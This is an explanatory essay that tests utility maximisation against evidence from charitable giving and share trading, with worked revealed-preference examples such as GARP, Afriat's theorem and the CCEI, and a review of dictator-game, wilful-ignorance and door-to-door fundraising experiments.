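# Do people maximise utility? Evidence from charitable giving and the stock market

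## What economists assume about the individual

Utility maximisation is the assumption that people choose the option they rank highest among those they can afford. It underlies most of microeconomics, the part of economics that deals with individual households and firms. Economists use it to predict what people will buy, how much they will save and which risks they will take. They also use it to judge choices, since someone who passes over the option they rank highest seems to have made a mistake. Psychologists and many economists doubt that the assumption describes real people well. Part of the disagreement is about what the assumption means, because the phrase covers several claims, and some of them can be false while others are true.

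Ruth and Tom are invented examples. Ruth gives £20 a month to a charity that treats malaria abroad. She tells nobody, and she will never meet a patient. Tom bought two shares at £100 each. One now trades at £130 and the other at £70. He needs cash and sells the share that has risen, because he would hate to sell the other at a loss.

Ruth appears to break only the assumption that people seek their own gain. She is not gambling, her choices are consistent, and she may know exactly what the charity does with her money. Tom is self-interested, but he lets the £100 he once paid affect his choice, even though, tax aside, it has no bearing on what either share will be worth next year. The sale alone does not show why. He may believe, without evidence, that the fallen share will recover, in which case his beliefs are at fault. Or he may have a sound forecast but be unable to bear taking a loss,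 in which case he weighs outcomes in a way that the usual theory of choice under risk does not allow.

### Ranking, budget and choice

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. Suppose Ruth has £40 a month left after her bills, which she can spend on cinema trips at £10 each and gifts to the charity at £20 each. If *c* is the number of trips and *g* the number of gifts, her budget is 10*c* + 20*g* ≤ 40. She can spend all of it in three ways. The table shows these and a fourth option that she would like but cannot afford, and it numbers her preferences in two ways.

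| Option | Cost | One numbering | Another numbering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four trips, two gifts | £80 | 4 | 900 |
| Two trips, one gift | £40 | 3 | 12 |
| Four trips, no gift | £40 | 2 | 11 |
| No trips, two gifts | £40 | 1 | 0 |

Ruth takes two trips and one gift whichever column we use, because only the order of the numbers matters. The philosopher Daniel Hausman insists in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* (2023) that utility in the modern sense is neither pleasure nor usefulness, and that it "is not something people seek or accumulate". Saying that Ruth maximises utility means that she ranks no affordable option above the one she picked. A gift can be among the things she wants.

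### Four separate claims

Economists usually assume more about people than the simple model of Ruth's £40 does. Thaler (2016), in *Behavioral Economics*, lists the standard assumptions that people have well-defined preferences and unbiased beliefs, make the best possible choice given both, and act mainly out of self-interest. A person who fits this description is called *homo economicus*. Dhami's *Principles of Behavioral Economics* portrays him as having unlimited attention and computing power, and as happy to lie or break a promise if he benefits. It helps to separate these assumptions into four claims.

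One assumption is that preferences are consistent, which mainly means that they meet two conditions. A person can compare any two options, even if only to judge them equally good (completeness), and if they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C (transitivity). The usual argument for transitivity is the "money pump". Someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and who starts with C, would pay £1 to swap C for B, another £1 to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. They would then own C again and be £3 poorer. Economists generally also assume that the ranking is stable for a while and does not depend on how the options are described, though Hausman thinks independence of context is hardly tenable even as an idealisation.

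Self-interest is an assumption about what people prefer. A self-interested person ranks options by their own consumption and comfort, and gives no weight to how other people fare.

The claim about risk is that people follow expected utility, the rule that values a gamble by the utility of each outcome weighted by its probability. A coin toss for £100 or nothing is worth half the utility of £100 plus half the utility of nothing. The rule requires independence, which means that if two gambles differ in only one prize, a person should prefer the gamble with the prize they like better. A saver who judges every investment solely by its worst possible outcome violates this condition. She can rank all investments consistently, want only her own gain and know the odds exactly. Yet she is indifferent between a coin toss for £100 or nothing and a coin toss for £50 or nothing, because the worst outcome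 is the same. Nobody can follow expected utility without a consistent ranking, so anyone caught in a money pump violates both consistency and expected utility.

The last claim is that people's beliefs are accurate. The theory of rational choice requires only that a person's degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. Someone who violates those laws will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. But as Hausman notes, the theory sets no rules for where the beliefs should come from. A man who puts all his savings into a share because he is convinced, for no good reason, that it will double can satisfy every axiom. Finance assumes more. In an earlier article on behavioural finance, Thaler describes its "representative agent", an imaginary investor who stands in for all the others, as someone who follows expected utility theory and makes unbiased forecasts, which do not err systematically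 in one direction.

Of the four assumptions, economic theory strictly needs only consistency, along with the premise that people act on their ranking. Expected utility is used when outcomes are uncertain, and much of everyday economics does without it. Assuming accurate beliefs is convenient because, if people know the facts, the model does not have to specify what they believe.

Self-interest is also an assumption of convenience, though a deeply rooted one. Hausman (2023) discusses it in *Demand and Consumer Choice* under the name "acquisitiveness", meaning that consumers want more goods for themselves and nobody's preferences depend on anybody else's. Taken literally, this rules out buying food for famine victims through Oxfam. Hausman's charitable interpretation is that economists know the assumption is false and regard it as a useful exaggeration about markets. They may not need to assume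 even that much. The English economist Philip Wicksteed, whose work Martin (2026) discusses, argued that supply and demand require only "non-tuism", a lack of concern for the particular person on the other side of the deal. A woman selling her car to pay for her sister's operation is acting for someone else, but she will bargain as hard as an egoist would.

In *Rational != Self-interested* (2014), the statistician Andrew Gelman writes that rationality is about means and self-interest is about ends. His example of behaviour that is neither rational nor self-interested is running into a burning building to rescue a goldfish with two days to live.

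### Money and utility

People often use the term "utility maximisation" for a narrower idea, payoff maximisation, which means choosing whatever brings oneself the most money or other explicit reward. Hodgson (2012), in *On the Limits of Rational Choice Theory*, carefully separates the two and blames much of the debate's confusion on critics and defenders who mixed them up.

The ultimatum game shows the difference between maximising utility and maximising one's own payoff. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other either accepts the division or refuses it, in which case both get nothing. A payoff maximiser accepts any positive offer, since a little money is better than none. Experiments in many societies seldom produced the result that payoff maximisation predicts, and play varied between cultures. But a player who refuses a low offer may still be maximising utility,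 if they rank fair treatment above a small sum of money.

Even people who care only about themselves can maximise utility without maximising money when they face risk. Hodgson gives the example of a choice between $10 for certain and a 2 per cent chance of $1,000. Some people take the $10 even though the gamble is worth $20 on average, so they are not maximising expected money. But if the utility of a sum is its square root, each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. The certain $10 then has a utility of about 3.2 and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.02 × 31.6, or about 0.6, so taking the $10 maximises expected utility.

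Hodgson thinks payoff maximisation has been refuted. He also thinks no evidence could refute utility maximisation, which he considers a weakness of the theory. Some economists, including Glenn Harrison and Ken Binmore, still defend payoff maximisation. They argue that people come close to it once the rewards are large enough and they have had time to learn the game. Herbert Gintis instead dropped the assumption that people care only about themselves but kept the assumption that they are consistent, and with it utility maximisation.

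### From Mill to von Neumann and Morgenstern

Economists assumed a self-interested individual before they put the assumption into mathematics. In an essay first published in 1836 and collected in *Essays on Some Unsettled Questions of Political Economy*, Mill wrote that political economy treats man solely as a being who desires wealth and can judge how to get it, held back only by his dislike of work and his wish to enjoy costly pleasures now. He compared this to geometry, which defines a line as having length but no breadth, although nobody has ever drawn one. He added that no political economist "was ever so absurd as to suppose that mankind are really thus ...". He meant the simplification for parts of life where gain is the main aim, and thought the results should then be corrected for other motives. His critics still accused him of inventing a man obsessed with money. Persky (1995),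 in *The Ethology of Homo Economicus*, thinks this unfair, since Mill's economic man also wanted leisure, luxury and sexual relations.

Utility entered the theory of the consumer in the 1870s. In *The Road to Rationalization*, Hands traces the theory through three stages from that point. Economists developed each stage partly to bring the theory closer to what they could observe. William Stanley Jevons and his contemporaries thought of utility as a quantity of pleasure, which nobody could measure. By the 1930s and 1940s, economists had largely stopped treating utility as a quantity and used it only to rank a person's options, as in Ruth's table.

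In 1938, Paul Samuelson tried to explain choice without referring to mental states. His approach, revealed preference, infers what people prefer from what they chose when they could have afforded something else. If Ruth buys two trips and one gift when she could have afforded four trips, she reveals that she prefers the mixture. She should then not buy four trips in another month when she can still afford the mixture. Choices that pass a sufficiently strict test of this kind are consistent with a complete and transitive ranking. The test needs only records of prices and purchases.

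Hausman objects that records of choices never reveal preferences on their own. At the end of Shakespeare's play, Romeo takes poison, although he could in fact have eloped with Juliet. This doesn't show that he preferred death to eloping, because he thought she was dead. Inferring a preference from a choice therefore requires an assumption about what the chooser believed. The objection seems right to me as a point about meaning, but it matters little when the chooser clearly knows the options, as in most experiments with posted prices.

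The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern extended the theory to gambles in the 1940s. They showed that if a person's preferences among gambles are consistent and independent, and meet some technical conditions, the person's choices can be described as always picking the gamble with the highest expected utility. To find the utilities, we can assign 1 to £100 and 0 to nothing, then ask what chance of winning £100 the person would regard as exactly as good as £40 in hand. If the answer is 60 per cent, £40 has a utility of 0.6. The theory then predicts that this person will choose the £40 over an even chance of £100, although the gamble pays £50 on average. These utilities carry more information than Ruth's because the gaps between them are meaningful, as gaps between temperatures are, though the zero and the size of the unit remain arbitrary.

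### Why giving and share trading

The standard argument, which Milton Friedman made famous in 1953, is that people need only behave as if they solved equations to maximise utility. Dhami accepts this provided that economists test the resulting predictions rigorously. Charitable giving and the stock market offer demanding tests of different parts of the theory.

Charitable giving challenges the assumption that people are self-interested. The donor hands over money and gets no goods in return, and Hausman observes that most people do not decide how much to give to disaster relief by asking how much the gift will improve their own well-being. Researchers can also vary what a gift costs the donor and check whether the donor's choices fit a consistent ranking of the options.

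Charitable giving is a poor place to study the other two claims. Donors seldom face gambles with known odds, so their giving provides little evidence about expected utility. Their mistaken beliefs are hard to detect because they rarely learn what their money achieved, and no competitor profits when they choose badly. The gift itself also doesn't show why the donor gave. Ruth's secrecy makes a wish for praise unlikely, but she may still give for the pleasure of feeling generous.

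Share trading is a good setting for testing the claims about risk and belief, and it avoids the most common objections to evidence against them. Thaler lists the reasons economists have given for expecting people to end up behaving as the textbooks assume: mistakes are random and cancel out, people think harder when the stakes are high, they learn with practice, and markets drive out those who keep getting things wrong. Most of these objections apply to laboratory games played for a few pounds. Share trading involves real money, repeated decisions of the same kind, prices that show traders how each decision turned out, and rivals ready to profit from errors. If systematic mistakes survive there, they are hard to attribute to carelessness over small sums.

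Trading cannot test whether people are self-interested, because an investor who means to leave everything to Oxfam has the same reason to buy low and sell high as a miser. Trades also reflect both beliefs and preferences, as Tom's did. Hillary Clinton had proposed closing private prisons, and shares in the companies that run them rose sharply when Donald Trump won the presidency in 2016. The rise reflected both investors' wish for higher returns and their new opinion of what the government would do, and the two cannot be separated using the price alone.

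## Can utility maximisation be refuted?

Testing utility maximisation on donors and investors is useful only if some behaviour would count against it. Hodgson argues that any behaviour can be made to fit the theory, so critics who cite experiments against it and defenders who cite experiments in its favour make the same mistake.

### The argument that no evidence counts

Hodgson starts from the fact that nobody can observe utility. An experimenter sees which option a person takes and how much it pays, but cannot see how highly the person ranks it. Paul Samuelson conceded in 1937, a year before he proposed revealed preference, that any observable behaviour might conceivably result from maximising utility.

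A defender of the theory can also assume that an option has an unobserved benefit. Suppose people in an experiment choose a gamble worth $4 on average over one worth $5. The defender can reply that these people may enjoy losing, or like to see others win. Once we count that pleasure, the $4 gamble has the higher utility and the choice fits the theory.

A defender of utility maximisation can explain away even choices that look inconsistent. A diner who orders steak on one visit to a restaurant and fish on the next seems to have reversed a preference, but the steak may have been disappointing, or the diner may have seen a report about mad cow disease in between. Hodgson generalises this by writing utility as *U* = f(*X*, *E*), where *X* is what the person consumes and *E* is everything else about the circumstances. Even if f never changes, *E* always changes a little, so a defender can attribute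 any reversal to *E*. The same argument applies to cyclical preferences. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, they made those choices at different moments, and the C they rejected was not quite the same as the C they later chose. Hodgson therefore doubts that a money pump could ever prove anyone's preferences inconsistent.

He thinks the theory may be false, since people may not be maximising anything, so he does not call it a tautology. But he thinks no observation could show that it is false. He accepts that science depends on some unfalsifiable claims, such as the principle that every event has a cause. He complains, though, that economists have applied this theory to church attendance, suicide and even bacteria, and that it explains very little about any of them.

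The economist Amartya Sen (1977) had already made a related objection in *Rational Fools*, that economists argue in a circle when they explain behaviour by preferences and then define preferences only by behaviour. Such an economist would say that Ruth gives £20 a month to charity because she prefers to, but his only evidence for that preference is that she gives the money. Sen also thought that economists expect too much of a single ranking when they use it to describe a person's interests, their welfare, their view of what they ought to do and their actual choices. These can differ, since Ruth might give out of duty and be no happier for it.

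### What the reply assumes

The reply to Hodgson is that we don't need to observe utility to find choices that no utility function could have produced. Before looking at the choices, though, we must specify the goods, so that nobody can add a hidden attribute afterwards, and assume that the person's tastes stay the same during the test. We must also assume that the person prefers more to less, because someone indifferent between all outcomes would be maximising utility whatever they bought.

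Hodgson anticipates the assumption of stable tastes and answers that circumstances still change. He is right as a matter of logic, and Echenique (2021) likewise notes in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* that sufficiently unstable preferences can account for any data. But the same objection applies to every scientific experiment. A chemist who repeats a measurement on another day assumes that the day makes no difference, and nobody concludes that chemistry is untestable. Hodgson himself compares his argument to the Duhem-Quine thesis, the view that we can never test a hypothesis without relying on others. So he has shown that nobody can refute utility maximisation in isolation. Evidence can still refute utility maximisation combined with a fixed list of goods and stable tastes. If the goods are ordinary and the test is short, utility maximisation is the most doubtful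 of these three assumptions.

### A shopper who fails the test

Suppose a shopper has £12 a week to spend on packets of tea and coffee. The prices swap between the first week and the second.

| | Price of tea | Price of coffee | She buys | She pays | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | £1 | £2 | 2 tea, 5 coffee | £12 | £9 |
| Week 2 | £2 | £1 | 5 tea, 2 coffee | £12 | £9 |

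A person who buys basket A when basket B costs no more directly reveals a preference for A over B. If B costs less, the preference is strict, because the person could have bought B and spent the change on something extra. In week 1 the shopper reveals that she strictly prefers two tea and five coffee to five tea and two coffee, and in week 2 she reveals the opposite. No utility function can fit both choices, because it would have to give each basket a higher number than the other.

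Some inconsistencies appear only when we link several choices. A person indirectly reveals a preference for A over C if they directly reveal a preference for A over B and for B over C, or if a longer chain of directly revealed preferences links A to C. In the next example, the shopper has £5 a week and can also buy cocoa.

| | Prices (tea, coffee, cocoa) | She buys | Cost of week 1's basket | Cost of week 2's basket | Cost of week 3's basket |
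|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | £2, £1, £2 | 2 tea, 1 coffee | £5 | £4 | £6 |
| Week 2 | £2, £2, £1 | 2 coffee, 1 cocoa | £6 | £5 | £4 |
| Week 3 | £1, £2, £2 | 1 tea, 2 cocoa | £4 | £6 | £5 |

Her choices in any two of these weeks are consistent. In week 1, for instance, she could afford week 2's basket but did not choose it, and in week 2 she could not afford week 1's. But her choices across all three weeks are inconsistent, because she reveals that she prefers week 1's basket to week 2's, week 2's to week 3's, and week 3's to week 1's.

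Both shoppers violate the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP), which rules out both kinds of inconsistency. GARP requires that if a person reveals a preference for A over B, directly or indirectly, they never buy B when A costs strictly less.

### Afriat's theorem

In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases fits some well-behaved utility function if and only if the purchases satisfy GARP. A well-behaved utility function rises when the person gets more and does not jump when quantities change slightly.

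Anyone who maximises such a function satisfies GARP. If they buy A when they could afford B, A must have at least as much utility as B, and more if B was strictly cheaper. A cycle of these choices that included a strict preference would therefore imply that a basket has more utility than itself, which is impossible.

The converse is more surprising. If a person passes the test, we can always write down a utility function that their choices maximise. Suppose our first shopper had bought eight tea and two coffee in week 1, and two tea and eight coffee in week 2. Each basket costs £12 when she buys it and £18 in the other week, so GARP holds. Give any basket of *t* packets of tea and *c* of coffee a utility equal to the smaller of its costs at the two weeks' prices, *t* + 2*c* and 2*t* + *c*. Both of her baskets have a utility of 12. In week 1 she can afford only baskets for which *t* + 2*c*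 is at most 12, so none of them has a utility above 12. The same reasoning applies in week 2.

Afriat's general construction extends this idea to any number of purchases:

*U*(*x*) = the smallest value, over all purchases *k*, of *u*ₖ + *λ*ₖ(the cost of *x* at prices *k* − the amount spent on purchase *k*).

Here *u*ₖ is the utility of the basket bought in purchase *k*, and *λ*ₖ is a positive number that converts pounds into utility. When GARP holds, there are always numbers that give every purchased basket its own *u*ₖ. Any basket affordable at the time of purchase *k* costs no more than the amount spent, so the expression for *k* is at most *u*ₖ. The person therefore never passed over an affordable basket with higher utility.

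The theorem answers Hodgson's argument because its test covers every well-behaved utility function at once, so we do not need to know the function or guess its shape. It also breaks Sen's circle in a limited sense, since the ranking that explains one week's purchases has to fit the other weeks as well.

### Measuring a violation

GARP is a pass-or-fail test, so a shopper who makes a mistake worth a few pence fails, as does one who buys at random. Afriat therefore proposed the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), which runs from 0 to 1. To calculate it, we shrink every budget by the same proportion, compare each basket the person bought only with baskets that fit inside the smaller budget, and find the smallest reduction that removes every violation.

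If we shrink our first shopper's £12 budgets to 80 per cent, or £9.60, each week's budget still buys the other week's basket with money left over, so the contradiction remains. At 75 per cent each budget is £9, the cost of the other basket, so neither preference is strict and her choices no longer violate GARP. Her CCEI is therefore 0.75. The shopper who buys three drinks has a CCEI of 0.8.

Another measure is how much money a trader could make from the inconsistency. Echenique, Lee and Shum, in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, imagine a trader who buys each basket at the other week's prices. He buys five tea and two coffee for £9 at week 1's prices and sells them to the shopper for £12 in week 2. He also buys two tea and five coffee for £9 at week 2's prices and sells them to her for £12 in week 1. He makes £6 on the £24 she spends, which gives a money pump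 index of 25 per cent.

A trader can profit from someone whose choices are consistent with utility maximisation. Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, describe someone who buys a little food in normal times, when it is cheap, and a lot during a festival, when it is expensive. Swapping the two purchases would save money, yet the choices satisfy GARP, because the person may want a feast at the festival. For this reason, Echenique and his co-authors calculate the index only for choices that violate GARP.

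Economists often say that a person with a CCEI of 0.75 wastes a quarter of their income. Echenique thinks this is misleading, because waste means paying more than necessary for some result, and the result cannot be utility if no utility function fits the choices. Polisson and Quah defend a more careful version. Whichever well-behaved utility function we attribute to a person with a CCEI of 0.9, they could have reached the same utility on at least one purchase while spending about 10 per cent less. But for some such function, they could not have saved much more than that on any purchase. This definition seems sound, but it describes only the worst purchase under the best-fitting function, so we learn little from it about how often the person errs.

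Echenique gives an example of that weakness. In the first nine of ten periods, Alice spends 10 per cent of her budget on one good and 90 per cent on another, and in the last she reverses the shares. Bob switches between the same two patterns every period. Alice is plainly steadier, but with the prices Echenique chooses, both have a CCEI of 0.8.

### Where to draw the line

Researchers commonly treat a CCEI of 0.95 or more as close enough to utility maximisation, but the number has no theoretical basis. Varian (1990), in *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests*, suggested it "perhaps for sentimental reasons", presumably because statisticians usually use a 5 per cent significance level. He was studying 38 long-term patients in a psychiatric hospital who earned tokens and spent them on items such as cigarettes, milk and admission to dances. Over seven weeks the experimenters halved and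 doubled prices, so some relative prices varied by a factor of four. Nine patients violated GARP, and the lowest CCEI was 0.81. Other researchers have used cut-offs of 0.90 or 0.99, so someone with a CCEI of 0.93 passes at 0.90 but fails at 0.95 or 0.99.

A perfect CCEI of 1 does not guarantee consistency. Suppose our first shopper buys two tea and five coffee in week 1, as before, but four of each in week 2. In week 2 she could have bought week 1's basket for £9 instead of spending £12, so she strictly prefers four of each. But in week 1 four of each would also have cost £12, so her choice reveals that she likes week 1's basket at least as much, which violates GARP. If we shrink her week 1 budget by even a penny, she can no longer afford four of each and the violation disappears. Her CCEI is therefore 1, although a trader could still make £3 on the £24 she spends.

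Murphy and Banerjee (2014), in *A caveat for the application of the critical cost efficiency index*, reviewed four experimental studies and found that in three of them, most violations of consistency occurred despite a CCEI of 1. Treating a CCEI of 1 as proof of consistency therefore misses many violations.

Other indices share this flaw. Chen, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation*, proved that no index can be both accurate and continuous. An accurate index gives a perfect score only to choices that satisfy GARP, and a continuous one changes only slightly when the choices change slightly. Suppose our shopper had bought 3.99 packets of tea and 4.02 of coffee in week 2. That basket would have cost £12.03 in week 1, which was more than she could afford, so GARP would hold. An accurate index has to jump between that basket and four packets of each, while a continuous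 one has to give both baskets a perfect score.

They also found, reassuringly for users of the CCEI, that when it equals 1, arbitrarily small changes to the baskets are enough to make the choices consistent. The practical remedy is to report both the index and whether the choices satisfy GARP.

### Test power

Passing a GARP test is weak evidence of utility maximisation if people choosing at random would usually pass too. In *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, Bronars (1987) proposed measuring a test's power by simulating people who choose at random from the same budgets and calculating the share who violate GARP.

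With the first shopper's two budgets, a random chooser who spends all £12 in week 1 buys anywhere from 0 to 12 packets of tea, with every amount equally likely. Their basket would have cost less than £12 in week 2 only if it contained fewer than four packets, which has a probability of one third. Likewise, the probability that their week 2 basket would have been cheaper in week 1 is one third. GARP fails only if both happen, so the power is one ninth, or about 11 per cent. If we count only a CCEI below 0.95 as a failure, the power drops to 9 per cent. The shopper's failure is therefore informative, but a pass would have been almost no evidence of utility maximisation, because a random chooser passes GARP eight times in nine.

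The power of a GARP test depends on how the budgets cross. If prices stay the same and the shopper's income doubles, she cannot violate GARP, because she could not have afforded the second week's basket in the first week. Adding budgets that cross makes the test much more powerful. *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (2024), which applies a related test to a survey with 19 constrained rounds, simulated 100 random choosers for each participant, and none of the simulated choosers passed.

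Supermarket records show how much a test's power matters outside the laboratory. Echenique, Lee and Shum studied the food purchases of 494 American households over two years and found that 396 violated GARP. The typical money pump index was only about 6 per cent of food spending, or $12.80 a month, and errors in the recorded prices could have accounted for it. *Are consumers rational?* (Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues, 2021) reports an average CCEI of 0.95 for the same households, which looks comfortably high.

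They then reversed the burden of proof by assuming that each household buys at random until the evidence suggests otherwise. For each household they kept the budgets fixed and repeatedly shuffled the proportions in which it bought the goods between periods, recalculating the CCEI each time. A household that responds sensibly to prices should score higher than most of its shuffled versions. They could distinguish only 10 per cent of households from random buyers at the 1 per cent significance level, and only 40 per cent at the more lenient 10 per cent level. The high average CCEI therefore came partly from budgets that made low scores unlikely. The remaining households did not necessarily buy at random, since a weak test misses many people who have stable preferences.

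A person's consistency score in one setting is also a poor guide to their score in another. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, compared how consistent 1,055 customers of a Chinese supermarket chain were in their grocery purchases and in an experiment about risk. The two sets of scores were uncorrelated. This could mean that consistency is not a general ability, but season, time of day and discounts also affected the supermarket scores, so those scores probably reflected more than the customers' preferences.

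### What a test has to hold fixed

Evidence can therefore refute only a specific version of utility maximisation, which claims that one person, choosing among listed goods over a stated period, acts on a single stable ranking in which more is better. A test has to hold fixed the goods, the tastes and who is choosing. Our first shopper's purchases would make sense if she liked coffee, her flatmate liked tea, and they took turns shopping on a shared account. The budgets must also cross often enough for the test to detect people who choose at random.

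Researchers who see only someone's grocery bills must also assume that the person's ranking of groceries doesn't depend on the rest of their spending. Experimenters avoid some of these problems by setting the prices and budgets themselves, as they have done with gifts and gambles. Tests of whether investors are rational require an extra assumption about how markets reward risk, so when a test fails, it is unclear whether investors are irrational or that assumption is wrong.

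Hodgson's argument still holds against anyone who leaves all of this open and says only that people maximise something. He is also right that fitting a utility function to a choice does not explain it. Someone who always spends half their budget on tea and half on coffee satisfies GARP, even if they do so out of habit.

A defender of utility maximisation can still appeal to unseen motives if they commit to those motives in advance. If we added Tom's dislike of realising losses to his utility function after he sold, it would explain only that sale. But if we assume that his dislike will stay the same, we can predict which shares he will sell next year, then check that prediction against his trades and may turn out to be wrong.

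## Giving as evidence against pure self-interest

Many people give to charity, as Ruth does with her £20 a month. According to *Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving* (2010), a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research, Americans gave more than $300 billion in 2008, over 2 per cent of GDP, and about 90 per cent of people gave something. Someone who cared only about their bank balance would give nothing unless the gift brought in more than it cost, as a shop's donation to a local school might.

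These totals count against payoff maximisation, but they do not show that donors care about other people. A donor who pays to escape embarrassment may be as self-interested as someone who takes a taxi to escape the rain. To separate such motives, researchers have varied what people can do with their money and how easily they can avoid deciding whether to give.

### Dictator games

In a dictator game, one person decides how to divide money with another, who cannot refuse or retaliate, so a payoff maximiser keeps everything. In the first such experiment in economics, in 1986, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler asked students to choose between splitting $20 equally with another student and keeping $18 of it. Three quarters chose the equal split, but the money was imaginary, which may have made them more generous. Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2025) compared real with hypothetical money in *Paying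 £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games* and found that the hypothetical choices clustered more tightly around the equal split.

Forsythe and colleagues (1994) used real money and let dictators choose from a wider range of divisions. Dictators gave away about 20 per cent of the money on average. In *Dictator games*, Engel (2011) pooled the many experiments that followed and found that dictators gave about 28 per cent on average and that 64 per cent of them gave something. About a third therefore gave nothing, as payoff maximisation predicts.

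One objection is that dictators give because the experimenter seems to expect it. Hoffman and colleagues roughly halved giving by arranging the game so that even the experimenters could not tell who had given what. But *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025) reports that telling participants the researchers' hypothesis changed what they thought the study was for but not how they behaved, in a dictator game or in two other tasks. This does not fully answer the objection, because participants can infer what is expected from the game itself. Someone in authority hands a student money and asks whether she would like to share it, and her only other option is to give nothing.

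### The option of taking

In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, List (2007) tested this by letting some dictators take money. Students at the University of Maryland each received $5, and the dictators received another $5 that they could share. In a second version, the dictator could also take $1 from the recipient, and in a third, up to $5. In a fourth, both players first earned their money by sorting post for a charity for half an hour.

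| Version | Dictators | Share who gave | Average transfer to the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving only | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Could take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Could take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Could take up to $5, money earned | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

If dictators simply ranked the possible divisions of the money, the option of taking $1 should not have had this effect. A dictator who would rather give $1 than nothing might prefer to take $1, but he has no reason to switch to giving nothing, which he could have done all along. The share of givers should therefore have fallen by no more than the share who took the dollar. It fell by 36 percentage points, yet List's averages imply that only about ten of the 46 dictators, or a fifth, took the dollar. The baseline group was small, so chance may explain part of the gap.

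List's explanation is that the options signal what counts as decent behaviour. When dictators can only give, giving nothing is the most selfish thing they can do, but when they can also take, giving nothing looks restrained. Bardsley had already found a similar effect. Engel's meta-analysis did not find one, but Zhang and Ortmann (2014) rechecked Engel's data and found that the option of taking clearly reduced giving.

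List's results weaken the evidence for generosity, but they are still inconsistent with payoff maximisation. A payoff maximiser who could take $5 would take all of it. The median dictator in the third version took $4.50, so at least half left the recipient something. When both players had earned their money, two thirds of dictators neither gave nor took, and only 13 of 47 took anything.

### Choosing not to know

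People also become less generous when they can avoid learning whom they are hurting. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, asked participants to choose between option A, which paid them $6 and a stranger $1, and option B, which paid each of them $5. Of the participants, 73 per cent chose B, giving up $1 so that the stranger would have $4 more.

In another version, participants could see their own payoffs but not the stranger's, which might be the same as before or reversed. If they were reversed, A was better for both people. Participants could find out for free by clicking a button. Someone who would give up $1 to help the stranger should always click, because they need to know which option helps. But 44 per cent chose without clicking, and generous choices became significantly less common.

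Later researchers have repeated this result many times. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed it in a double-blind experiment, where not even the experimenter could link a choice to the person who made it. Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, in *Ignorance by choice*, pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people and found that 40 per cent avoided the information, which reduced generous choices by about 16 percentage points. Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, compared 14 published experiments, in which between 16 and 73 per cent of participants stayed ignorant. Fewer do so when they have to choose explicitly whether to look, and some of those who don't look may not be paying attention.

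A larger experiment shows that people's motives are mixed. Vu, Molho and colleagues (2023), in *Giving (in) to help an identified person*, offered 1,765 people a choice between 60p for themselves with 10p for a poor child, and 50p for each. With full information, over 90 per cent chose the equal payment. When people had to choose whether to see the child's payoff, more than half did not look, and among those whose interests conflicted with the child's, the share choosing the equal payment fell to about 60 per cent. Of those who looked and found a conflict, 97 or 98 per cent chose the equal payment. So roughly a third of the generous choices depended on people not having ignorance as an excuse, and many of the rest came from people who had chosen to look.

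### Avoiding the request

In *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012) studied whether donors outside the laboratory give reluctantly. They sent fundraisers to 7,668 households in wealthy towns around Chicago to collect for either a well-known local children's hospital or an unfamiliar hurricane research centre in another state. Some households had no warning. Others found a flyer on the doorknob the day before, giving the hour of the visit, and some of these flyers included a box to tick if the household did not want to be disturbed.

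People who enjoy giving should use the warning to be at home, while people who dislike refusing should use it to stay away. Without a flyer, 41 per cent of households opened the door. The flyer reduced that share by 9 per cent, and the flyer with the box reduced it by 23 per cent. The plain flyer did not change how many households gave, but the one with the box reduced the number by 28 per cent for the hospital and 40 per cent for the research centre. Almost all the lost gifts were of $10 or less. Only one household gave by post or online, which suggests that people were not avoiding the visit just to save time, since willing donors could still have given that way.

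The evidence is weaker for the hospital alone than for the two charities together. In the raw figures, slightly more households gave to the hospital when they had the box. A fall appears only after adjusting for the fundraiser, date and place, and it is not statistically significant. The adjustment is reasonable because the researchers did not run every version on every day.

DellaVigna and colleagues then wrote the motives into a utility function. Leaving out gifts by post, it is

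*U* = *u*(*W* − *g*) + *a* · *v*(*g*) − *s*(*g*),

where *W* is the person's wealth and *g* the gift. The first term is the utility of the money they keep, and the second is their satisfaction from giving, which is larger if *a* is larger. The last term is the discomfort of giving little or nothing while the fundraiser is watching. It shrinks as the gift grows, and anyone who is out avoids it altogether.

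Suppose that refusing a collector at the door would cause Ann discomfort worth $3.75, and that each dollar she gives, up to $10, reduces this by 37.5 cents. She values each dollar that reaches the hospital as much as 70 cents of her own spending. She would never post a cheque, because she would lose 30 cents on every dollar. At the door, she gives $10 because the reduction in discomfort exceeds that loss. This leaves her $3 worse off than if she had been out, but refusing would have left her $3.75 worse off. Giving therefore maximises her utility once she has been asked, although she would have preferred not to be asked.

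They used the visits and a separate experiment with paid surveys to estimate that refusing cost people about $3.75 for the hospital and $1.44 for the research centre, and that half of those who gave would have preferred to avoid the fundraiser. These sums depend on the shape of the utility function, but the fall in the number of people opening the door does not. Door-to-door collections made up only about 5 per cent of the giving that people reported in the researchers' survey, with very large donations capped at $1,000, and the researchers warn that people may give to their main charities for other reasons.

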